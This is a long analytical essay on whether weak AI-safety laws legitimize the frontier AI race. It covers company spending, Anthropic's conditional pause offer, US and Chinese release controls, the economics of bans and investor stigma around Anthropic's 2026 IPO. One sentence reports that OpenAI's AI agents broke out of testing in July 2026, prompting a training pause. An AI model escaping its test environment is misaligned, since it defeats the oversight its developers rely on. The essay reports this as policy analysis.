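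Abiri mostly documents arguments made in speeches, hearings and submissions to the government. These are good evidence that national security is a popular reason for opposing regulation, but weaker evidence about why companies build AI quickly, since a company interested only in profit would also have good reason to make them. The arguments also do not always succeed. Congress did not enact the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, although its supporters said that America could lose to China without it.

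### Spending before the laws

Companies were racing before any American state had a frontier AI law. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within three months Microsoft had committed a reported $10 billion to OpenAI and added its technology to the Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Google announced a rival chatbot in February 2023.

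The table shows capital spending by four large technology companies alongside the main rules that covered frontier AI. The spending figures are rounded from the companies' financial reports and cover all buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses. Most of the growth since 2023 went into data centres and their chips.

| Year | Combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Main rules for frontier AI |
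|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $150 billion | None |
| 2023 | About $150 billion | In October, President Biden orders developers to report their largest training runs |
| 2024 | About $230 billion | The EU's AI Act becomes law; most duties come later |
| 2025 | More than $350 billion | Trump cancels Biden's order in January; EU duties for general-purpose models begin in August; California enacts SB 53 in September; New York enacts the RAISE Act in December |
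| 2026 | More than $600 billion planned at the start of the year | SB 53 takes effect in January; New York amends its law in March; Illinois enacts one in July |

Spending had more than doubled by the time Newsom signed SB 53, so the state laws can't have started the race. Trump cancelled Biden's order, a clear case of incremental regulation, in January 2025. If racing had depended on the respectability that such an order provides, the cancellation should have slowed spending, but spending rose faster than before. However, Trump was openly enthusiastic about the industry, so the companies lost one kind of official support and gained another within days.

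In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came closer to a test of respectability alone. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. But signers get a simpler way to show that they comply, and others can expect more questions from regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed.

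Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was on the wrong path and that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Both companies gave up some of the good standing that comes with signing, but they kept their legal permission to operate.

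Neither Meta nor xAI seems to have slowed down as a result. Meta's capital spending, including leases, rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect between $115 billion and $135 billion that year. xAI announced $20 billion in new funding the same month, then merged with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in February. Also in January, the European Commission opened an unrelated investigation, under the EU's law on online platforms, into sexualised images that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced on the social network X.

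Meta and xAI are a small and unusual sample. Meta funds much of its AI work with advertising revenue, and xAI's founder was extremely rich and had little interest in pleasing regulators. A company that relied more on cautious business customers might have found it harder to refuse. The companies that signed presumably expected some benefit, even if it was only facing fewer questions.

The larger difficulty is that the timing shows how the race began, not what sustains it now. In 2022 the large technology companies could pay for their AI projects from existing profits. By 2026 their plans were several times bigger and needed more outside money, land and electricity, so more people had to cooperate. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Respectability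 could have become more important as the sums grew, even though the race started without it.

### Anthropic's case for slowing together

Anthropic has stated the competitive argument more fully than any other frontier company, and did so while asking for a slowdown. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* described how its models were speeding up its own research. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it added to its systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If AI speeds up AI research in this way, a company that falls behind has weaker tools for catching up.

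*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic would not do so alone, because it thinks a lone pause would only change who was in front and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

In September, Amodei turned this into a plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits on the pace of development among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs the rest of the industry and, for some measures, government help, while the third needs other countries. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models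 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. But he considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) found a similar position in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. He concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not pace development on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves itself.

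Some people doubt that Anthropic's offer to pause is sincere. Outlook Business quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks Anthropic wants people to discuss a pause it has no plan to make, with its share sale in mind. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused the company of warning about disaster and racing ahead anyway. It is easy to announce a condition that rivals are unlikely to meet. But a company that really wanted to slow down and feared that nobody would follow would be sensible to set the same condition, so the offer alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere.

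Companies' actions show that competition leaves them some room to be cautious. OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents broke out of testing in July 2026, Axios reported. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause. Anthropic brought in evaluators without waiting for its rivals. These are small departures from racing, and OpenAI's pause followed a frightening accident, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can slow down unless all do.

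Amodei also says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he doesn't list the practices that spread. If he is right, companies care what talented people think of them, and this can push them towards caution as well as speed.

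Antitrust law may help keep the race going. Felstead explains that American law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest kinds of antitrust offence. A pact to stop developing and releasing models might look like such an agreement, and the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that it existed. Courts might not accept safety as a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. A company may slow down alone without breaking this law, but the companies say that would achieve little. The cleanest solution, according to Felstead, is a statute that orders developers to stop at specified levels of capability, so that they would not need an agreement with their rivals.

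### National-security framing as official approval

Critics of weak rules can reasonably reply that national-security framing is itself a form of official approval. When a president says that the country is winning and must keep winning, he tells investors, engineers and local officials that the companies are doing important work for the nation. A law requiring safety reports gives the companies much weaker approval. Perhaps racing does need legitimacy, and the companies get it from the White House instead of from state legislatures.

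The evidence doesn't rule out that competition and national security would drive the race without government approval. Joe Biden, who imposed reporting duties on developers, also insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. Trump removed the duties but kept the goal of American leadership. The US government hasn't wanted the American industry as a whole to stop at any time since ChatGPT appeared. So nobody has seen how companies would behave without that support, and their rising spending doesn't show that they could manage without it. Their submissions to the government suggest they value it.

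But this reply preserves the idea that racing needs approval while somewhat weakening the legitimization charge. If companies already get enough approval from national-security framing, they lose little when a state refuses to pass a disclosure law. Critics who want to slow the race would do better to challenge the framing, as Abiri does, than to oppose the law. These critics could answer that different people want different kinds of reassurance. Talk of beating China may satisfy a senator but not a nervous engineer or a European bank, who would rather hear that someone is supervising the company. That is possible, but Meta's experience in Europe does not support it.

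Framing AI development as a contest with China probably does more to keep it legal than to improve anyone's reputation. It gives lawmakers a reason not to forbid things, and it works best against strict rules, since a company can hardly claim that publishing a safety plan will lose the contest. Legislators who want to respond to public worry without being blamed for slowing American companies may therefore choose to require only disclosure. If so, weak laws are partly a result of the framing's political strength, and voting them down would not remove the resistance to stricter ones.

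## The view that only the power to forbid matters

People who hold this view accept that competition drives the race, but they think governments could still stop frontier development by forbidding it. In their view, a company loses little when officials merely decline to praise it. They see weak AI rules as fairly harmless, because a company that already has legal permission gains little from the respectability such rules confer.

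Campaigners for a ban or treaty believe that the power to forbid matters. The superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar relies on legal force, as does the call for a ban that more than 1,000 people signed. But someone can want a ban and still think official praise matters, and most campaigners don't discuss the point. Michael Dickens comes closest to the view that only the power to forbid matters.

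### Dickens on weak and strong rules

Dickens wants a strong international agreement that bans superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, he calls weak rules good and strong ones "a lot better". He doubts that weak rules alone could prevent human extinction and would rather campaign for strong ones, though he admits his arguments are "far from definitive".

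He values weak rules mainly because they might make a ban or a pause possible. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who can build advanced AI, so it needs some way to monitor developers or their chips. If companies have to publish safety tests and can't punish whistleblowers, the public is more likely to hear when a model does something alarming, and a bad enough scare might persuade governments to pause development. He thinks less of mandatory safety frameworks, which he expects companies to drop when they become inconvenient. A legal duty to follow a framework might even lead a company to write an emptier one.

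Dickens also lists the drawbacks of weak rules. Campaigning for them takes time away from stronger measures, passing them may leave lawmakers less willing to pass more, and the rules delay the benefits of new technology. Companies say that rules could also interfere with better measures of their own, which he finds hard to believe. He doesn't mention the danger that weak rules legitimize racing. He may not have thought of it, but he fears extinction and was looking for reasons to hesitate, so the omission suggests that this is not an obvious worry even for people who want a ban.

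Supporting a bill that falls short of a ban can take almost no time. Dickens writes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act weren't competing with stronger bills, so a group that wanted a ban could support them with a short statement.

It is harder to say whether small steps lead to large ones. Dickens found cases in which strong rules followed weak ones and cases in which they didn't. Where they did, a change in public attitudes could have produced both. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. These experiments test how individuals respond to requests, so they would be weak evidence about legislatures even if their results had been consistent.

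### What US law requires

An American company does not need a federal licence to train a frontier model. Congress has never required one, and a company may do what the law does not forbid. The law firm Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint* notes that the country still lacks a comprehensive federal system of AI regulation. Developers have to obey copyright law and get building permits for new data centres, but they do not need anyone's approval for the model itself. If Congress did create a licence, companies could challenge it in court, partly on free-speech grounds.

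President Trump confirmed this default on 2 June 2026 in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed officials to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The same section rules out using the process to impose "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

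Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Sam Altman had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that such steps together amount to a licensing system for new models, regardless of the order's wording. It calls for Congress to replace that system with public rules and review by the courts.

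This view is fair as a description of release. A company that has just watched officials remove a rival's product will not treat their next request as optional. But OpenAI had already built GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to delay the release, and the delay lasted less than two weeks. The request didn't stop OpenAI from training its next model.

Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Two months later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Unlike the state disclosure laws, either proposal would let officials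 stop a model.

### What China requires before release

In China, companies need the state's cooperation before they offer a chatbot to the public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and algorithm filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt research and development that a company has not offered to the mainland public, so they don't require permission to train a model.

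Scholars disagree about whether the filing is a formality. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their assessments with local officials. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The pseudonymous Bit Wise investigated the dispute in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, by interviewing Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

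The interviews, from spring 2024, suggest that there are two parallel procedures. Ordinary algorithm registration is fairly easy. Public chatbots usually also need a much harder filing, in which the company gives the authorities test accounts to try the model before launch. If the authorities dislike its answers, the company retrains it and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The insiders all expected the authorities to care most about political and other forbidden content. A company can't exactly fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but some may repeat this process for a long time. The lawyers said that the procedures kept changing, so the details may be different now.

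Many companies get through the filing process. According to Bit Wise, 190 models had completed it by August 2024. By the end of October 2026, the total had reached 1,245 services, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system. The agency accepted 133 of them in September and October, about two a day. Another 955 applications that rely on models already on file had gone through a simpler local registration. The agency publishes only its acceptances, so outsiders can't count the companies that are still waiting or have given up.

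### Fast development under state permission

China's rules haven't prevented fast development. Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the measures took effect, according to a Compliance Week article arguing that published requirements can speed up a launch for companies that prepare. DeepSeek's R1 model put Chinese developers at the global frontier in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought a new model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks.

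Estimates of that gap vary with the measure. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. The research group Epoch AI measures the gap in time. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, which means China's industry is moving fast along with America's.

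The filing may account for some of the delay, but other causes are more obvious. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap could reach nine months because of American limits on chip exports, China's immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The chip limits are also a use of the power to forbid, but a foreign government imposes them, and they restrict an input to AI development. They seem to hinder Chinese developers more than China's own release rules do.

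China is a weaker test of whether companies can race without respectability, because its developers are well respected. After R1's success, the country's leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Communist Party meetings, and local governments used AI in important infrastructure with Beijing's encouragement. Beijing also doesn't seem to use the filing mainly to hold back capability. A government with the same procedure could slow its companies considerably if it tested models for dangerous abilities and regularly rejected them. Companies can tolerate having to ask permission as long as officials nearly always grant it eventually.

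### Disapproval and a ban in numbers

A hypothetical example shows why a ban and mere disapproval can have such different effects. A project costs 100 and has a 40% chance of winning a prize of 1,000, so its expected gain is 400 minus 100, or 300. If officials disapprove, and nervous investors and staff demand more money, raising the cost by 10%, the expected gain falls to 290 and the company still goes ahead. Disapproval would have to quadruple the cost before the expected gain fell to zero.

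Suppose the company still spends its 100 but gets none of the prize if the government enforces a ban before the company wins. If the chance of enforcement in time is *q*, the expected gain is 400 × (1 − *q*) − 100. The company would therefore expect to lose money only if *q* exceeded 75%. At 50%, it would still expect to gain 100.

If enforcement also brought a fine of 200, the threshold would fall to 50%. A ban may do less than its supporters hope if companies expect officials not to enforce it, so the power to forbid depends on inspectors and courts as well as on a statute.

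If the project instead costs 380, with the same chance of the same prize, the expected gain is only 20. The 10% rise in cost adds 38 and turns that gain into a loss of 18, so disapproval alone is enough to stop the project. Respectability therefore matters most when returns barely cover costs. A ban also becomes more powerful, since any chance of enforcement above 5% would give this project an expected loss.

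The example leaves out that real companies also decide how much to build. A company might expect an enormous profit from its first data centre and hardly any from its tenth. If disapproval raised its costs slightly, it could cancel the tenth and keep the other nine. The race would continue with less computing power and perhaps at a slower pace. This is a weakness in the view that only permission matters, because the critics of weak rules need to show only a slowdown. But disapproval would not have this effect if the company would build the tenth data centre even at the higher cost, or if a chip shortage had already limited it to nine.

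### Whether respectability makes a ban less likely

Critics of weak rules can reasonably reply that a respected industry is harder to ban. In the earlier example of a project that costs 100, if the chance of enforcement is 80%, the company expects to lose 20 and stays out. If a better reputation lowers that chance to 70%, the company expects to gain 20 and goes ahead. The better reputation changes the decision without reducing the cost of funding, staff or anything else.

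One way this could happen is through "regulation fatigue", Dickens's term for a loss of appetite for further rules. He finds no clear evidence for it or for the opposite effect.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 fits both possibilities. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord made self-regulation Washington's answer to a series of alarming safety failures. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled, while Dario Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". The one-page accord leaves room for future laws. If Congress now loses interest in blocking unsafe models, the critics will have a good example, although it will involve a voluntary pledge rather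 than a weak law.

The history of the state laws gives them less support. CSIS found that stricter state bills have failed while modest ones passed, but California's modest law can't have caused the defeat of its strict bill, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53. At most, the companies' voluntary safety policies had already reassured people.

Governments also withdraw permission from respectable industries when the evidence against their products is strong enough. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, because these were damaging the ozone layer. DuPont and other well-regarded companies made the chemicals. But DuPont could hope to sell substitutes, whereas a company told to stop building frontier AI would have no obvious replacement to sell.

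The reply matters most when a government is close to acting. If the chance of an enforced ban is 5% and respectability halves it, the project that costs 100 goes ahead either way. If the chance is near 75%, a small change in the industry's reputation could decide whether the project goes ahead. This is a reason to oppose a weak law only if the law would reassure politicians more than its incident reports would alarm them.

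### Four questions that divide the views

People who think racing needs approval, people who think competition is enough and people who think only permission matters expect different things to happen in the world. Four questions separate them:

1. Do investors care whether officials and the public approve of a frontier company? If they do, companies that lose approval should find money scarcer or more expensive. If investors look only at expected profits, they should pay attention to a law when it threatens sales and otherwise ignore it.

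2. What happens when a government turns hostile? Officials can criticise a company, stop buying from it or forbid it to sell. If criticism alone drives away staff and customers, respectability matters a great deal. If the company suffers only when officials cancel contracts or block its products, the government's power to buy and forbid matters more.

3. Does building need local consent? Frontier companies need data centres, and data centres need land, electricity and usually a permit. Residents who distrust the industry may be able to turn their disapproval into a legal refusal, which would make respectability matter even to someone who thinks that only permission counts.

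4. What do companies seek from rules? A company that needs respectability should welcome oversight that reassures the public, even at some cost. A company that mainly wants to keep its legal permission should prefer whichever rules best protect it from stricter ones, and should oppose any rule that lets officials say no.

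## Whether investors care about regulatory approval

Investors put more than $140 billion into Anthropic in 2026, the same year President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. This suggests that investors don't insist on official approval, although Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that investors who disliked the company's position might have bought anyway.

### Anthropic's share sale

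Trump gave his order in February, and the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By May, private investors had reportedly put in another $65 billion, valuing the company at about $965 billion, according to Particle News. In August, investors expected the stock-market listing to value it at around $2 trillion, according to a CNBC story cited by 杨宸 (Yang Chen) in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus in October, expectations ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Ro (2026) in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*.

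On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million of them instead of the planned 825 million. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the proceeds at $79.4 billion, still more than SpaceX raised in June. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. Google and Nvidia sell Anthropic computing power and chips, so they profit when it grows and have little reason to wait for regulatory approval.

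The shares have swung widely since. They closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December they reached a record intraday high of $123.18 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). The low came in the week when Axios reported that many employees thought their strongest models were unsafe to release. But technology shares had been falling for weeks, and Anthropic's recovered within days although nobody had resolved the employees' doubts.

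The investors who explained their doubts to Newsweek cited the valuation and the timing. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, thought the valuation was too high when so much was unknown about the size of the market and Anthropic's defences against competitors. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher thought that people who wait often get a better price. Neither cited a bad reputation, which is one possible explanation for the gap between $1.5 trillion and the hoped-for $2 trillion.

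By a rough comparison, investors were paying about as much for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in November as in May, even though a government order had taken two of its models off the market in between. In early May, Anthropic's sales were running at about $47 billion a year, and investors were paying about 20 times that. Ro gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, and Oreskovic gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months. Third-quarter revenue was therefore $16.9 billion, or about $68 billion a year, and the November price was about 22 times that. The two measures differ a little, since companies usually calculate an annual rate from their latest month rather than a full quarter.

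Their questions before the sale also suggest what they cared about. In preliminary meetings in San Francisco, potential investors repeatedly asked Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, about competition, pressure on profit margins from open models, and what would happen if data-centre construction slowed. The construction question partly concerns public opinion, because residents can delay a data centre, but investors may simply have wanted to know whether Anthropic would have enough computing power to sell.

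### The statement on pricing day

Anthropic set its IPO price on the day that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February the company had dropped its promises to pause on its own. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

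The share sale does not show whether investors cared about the accusation. Banks collect orders before they set the price, so most buyers had probably made up their minds by the time the statement appeared. Those who had read the prospectus already knew that Anthropic considered its own technology dangerous. Nobody can tell what the shares would have sold for without the statement. They rose on their first day and fell below $83 within about a week, so their price could be used to argue for an effect in either direction.

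### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that lists its main risks. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator "has approved or disapproved of these securities" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The Securities and Exchange Commission checks whether a company has disclosed what it must, not whether the shares are a good buy or the business is good for the world. So American investors are used to buying shares that no official has endorsed.

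Investors also can't do much to change Anthropic once they own shares. An independent trust will eventually choose most of the directors, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. An investor who disapproves of the company's behavior has to either sell their shares or not buy any in the first place.

Many of the warnings concern politics. Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The possible results it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It added that export controls on its models might return.

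Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The larger worry is that others will follow the government's lead. In a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in early October, Anthropic warned that official measures could damage its standing with customers, partners, employees and investors, however the disputes ended, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the final version, it warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). People who think racing needs approval have this mechanism in mind, and Anthropic considered it likely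 enough to mention.

In August, well before the prospectus was published, CNBC's sources expected it to list the public backlash against AI as a risk, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* also reported. In the published version, Anthropic warned that any controversy over safety, "whether actual or perceived", could do the business significant damage, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

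Anthropic said the rules it campaigns for could make compliance harder, delay its models or "otherwise slow our growth". Regulators had already used its voluntary disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors. Tighter Western rules could also help rivals in less regulated regions grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). These passages suggest that regulation could hurt companies, whereas critics of weak rules expect it to help them by making them look respectable. But the passages come from a list of risks, where a company would be unlikely to say that a law had improved its image.

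These warnings don't show how much investors care. If a prospectus omits an important fact, American law lets buyers sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, so lawyers include nearly everything that might matter. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. SpaceX, which relies on government contracts far more than Anthropic does, also warned investors about losing the government's goodwill. Companies usually list risks without saying how likely they are, and Anthropic would have had good reason to include the political risks even if it thought they were unlikely.

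The sale that followed shows only that the warnings didn't deter enough buyers to make it fail. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, describes investors as eager to invest despite the warnings because they hope for enormous returns. Official hostility might even appeal to some of them. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested in June that a ban on military work could deter some investors and attract others.

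### A forecast before and after the June order

The forecasting company FutureSearch had predicted Anthropic's value before the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June. FutureSearch repeated its forecasts six days later, while the models were still unavailable. The table gives the results from *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The low and high estimates mark a range that FutureSearch thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

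| Forecast | Before the order | With the order in force |
|---|---|---|
| Market value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| High estimate | $1.60 trillion | $1.84 trillion |
| Chance of a listing by 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |
| Yearly revenue rate in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion |

The median estimate rose slightly, which FutureSearch attributed to SpaceX's successful listing raising expectations for large AI companies. The order mostly increased the estimated downside risk. The low estimate fell 16% to $627 billion, and the estimated chance that Anthropic would fail to list by the following May rose from 12% to 22%.

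FutureSearch thought disclosure was a greater risk to the listing than demand. Anthropic would have to explain in its prospectus that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission could push the sale into 2027. FutureSearch also expected investors to pay less while the controls lasted. Both the possible delay and the lower price came from lost legal permission. FutureSearch did not separately estimate the effect of investors thinking less of a company simply because it was in trouble with the government.

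After the government lifted the controls on 30 June, FutureSearch raised the low estimate to about $720 billion, recovering roughly three-quarters of the loss. It expected some of the loss to last, because investors now knew that officials could impose controls again.

These are one forecaster's estimates, and no one can check a low estimate by direct observation. Anthropic later listed about four weeks before the median date FutureSearch had forecast in June, and at a higher value than the median forecast. That was a good result for the company, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether the worst cases had really become more likely.

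### What shunned companies pay for money

Anthropic's history is too short to show whether investors penalise a disreputable company year after year. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling have been disreputable for decades, and economists have studied how this affects their cost of capital, the yearly return that investors demand for their money. If many people refuse to own a company's shares, the price has to fall until other investors are willing to hold them. Those investors get the same profits for less money, so their return is higher, and the company has to give up more of its future profits for every dollar it raises.

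The best-known evidence comes from *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009), which compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with similar companies in less controversial industries. Pension funds, universities and other institutions that have to protect their reputations held fewer of these "sin stocks", and fewer analysts followed them. Between 1965 and 2006, sin stocks returned about 0.26 percentage points more per month (about 3 a year) than comparable stocks, after adjustments for size and other traits known to affect returns.

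*The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, finds that a company's cost of capital barely rises when socially minded investors sell its shares. Using a standard model of share prices and realistic figures for how much money those investors control, they calculated a rise of 0.0044 percentage points. They also could not detect any change in the cost of capital when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible American firms. By their calculation, socially minded investors would need to control more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise a company's cost of capital by one percentage point.

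Suppose AI companies raise $100 billion from investors. If stigma had the effect that Hong and Kacperczyk estimate, it would cost these companies about $3.1 billion a year, a serious expense even for a frontier company. Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate would put the cost about 700 times lower, at $4.4 million a year, which is less than some companies pay a single researcher.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

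A simplified version of the theory shows why a boycott usually does so little. Suppose some investors refuse to hold an industry's shares, and everyone else is equally willing to take risks. The industry's cost of capital then rises by

*P* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × *d* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*²).

Here *P* is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, *s* is the fraction of investors' money held by those who join the boycott, and *d* is the industry's share of the market's value. The industry's returns have *v* times the variance of the market's, where variance measures how much returns swing. *ρ* is the correlation between the industry's shares and all the others.

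If *P* is 6%, *v* is 4, the correlation is 0.7 and the industry makes up 5% of the market, a boycott by investors holding 10% of all money raises the cost of capital by about 0.07 percentage points, or $68 million a year on $100 billion. If investors holding half of all money joined, the added cost would be about $610 million a year. The increase would reach Hong and Kacperczyk's 3% only if the boycott covered about 83% of the money.

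The effect is small because the remaining investors can buy the shares that others sell and hold less of something else. This swap is easier when the industry's shares move more closely with other shares, so a higher correlation makes the effect smaller.

So if the theory is roughly right, most of the extra return on sin stocks must have come from something other than people refusing to own them. Hong and Kacperczyk thought that some of it compensated investors for the risk of lawsuits, which was large for tobacco companies. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), by David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi, found that the extra return disappeared after accounting for the companies' unusually high profits and cautious investment, two traits that go with high returns in other industries too. Frontier AI companies differ from tobacco companies here because they are spending as fast as they can.

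The very low estimate may be wrong. Investors don't swap shares as readily as the theory assumes, since many funds have fixed rules about what they hold. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, 2021) estimates that a dollar moving into the American stock market raises its total value by about five dollars. If prices are that sensitive to who is buying, a boycott could cost companies considerably more than $4.4 million. Berk and van Binsbergen also tested fairly mild disapproval, since leaving an index of responsible companies is much less serious than becoming as notorious as a cigarette maker.

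Apartheid aroused much stronger feeling than a lack of regulatory approval does. In the 1980s, American universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied the campaign in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999) and found little visible effect on those companies' share prices. One likely reason is that less scrupulous investors bought what the institutions sold.

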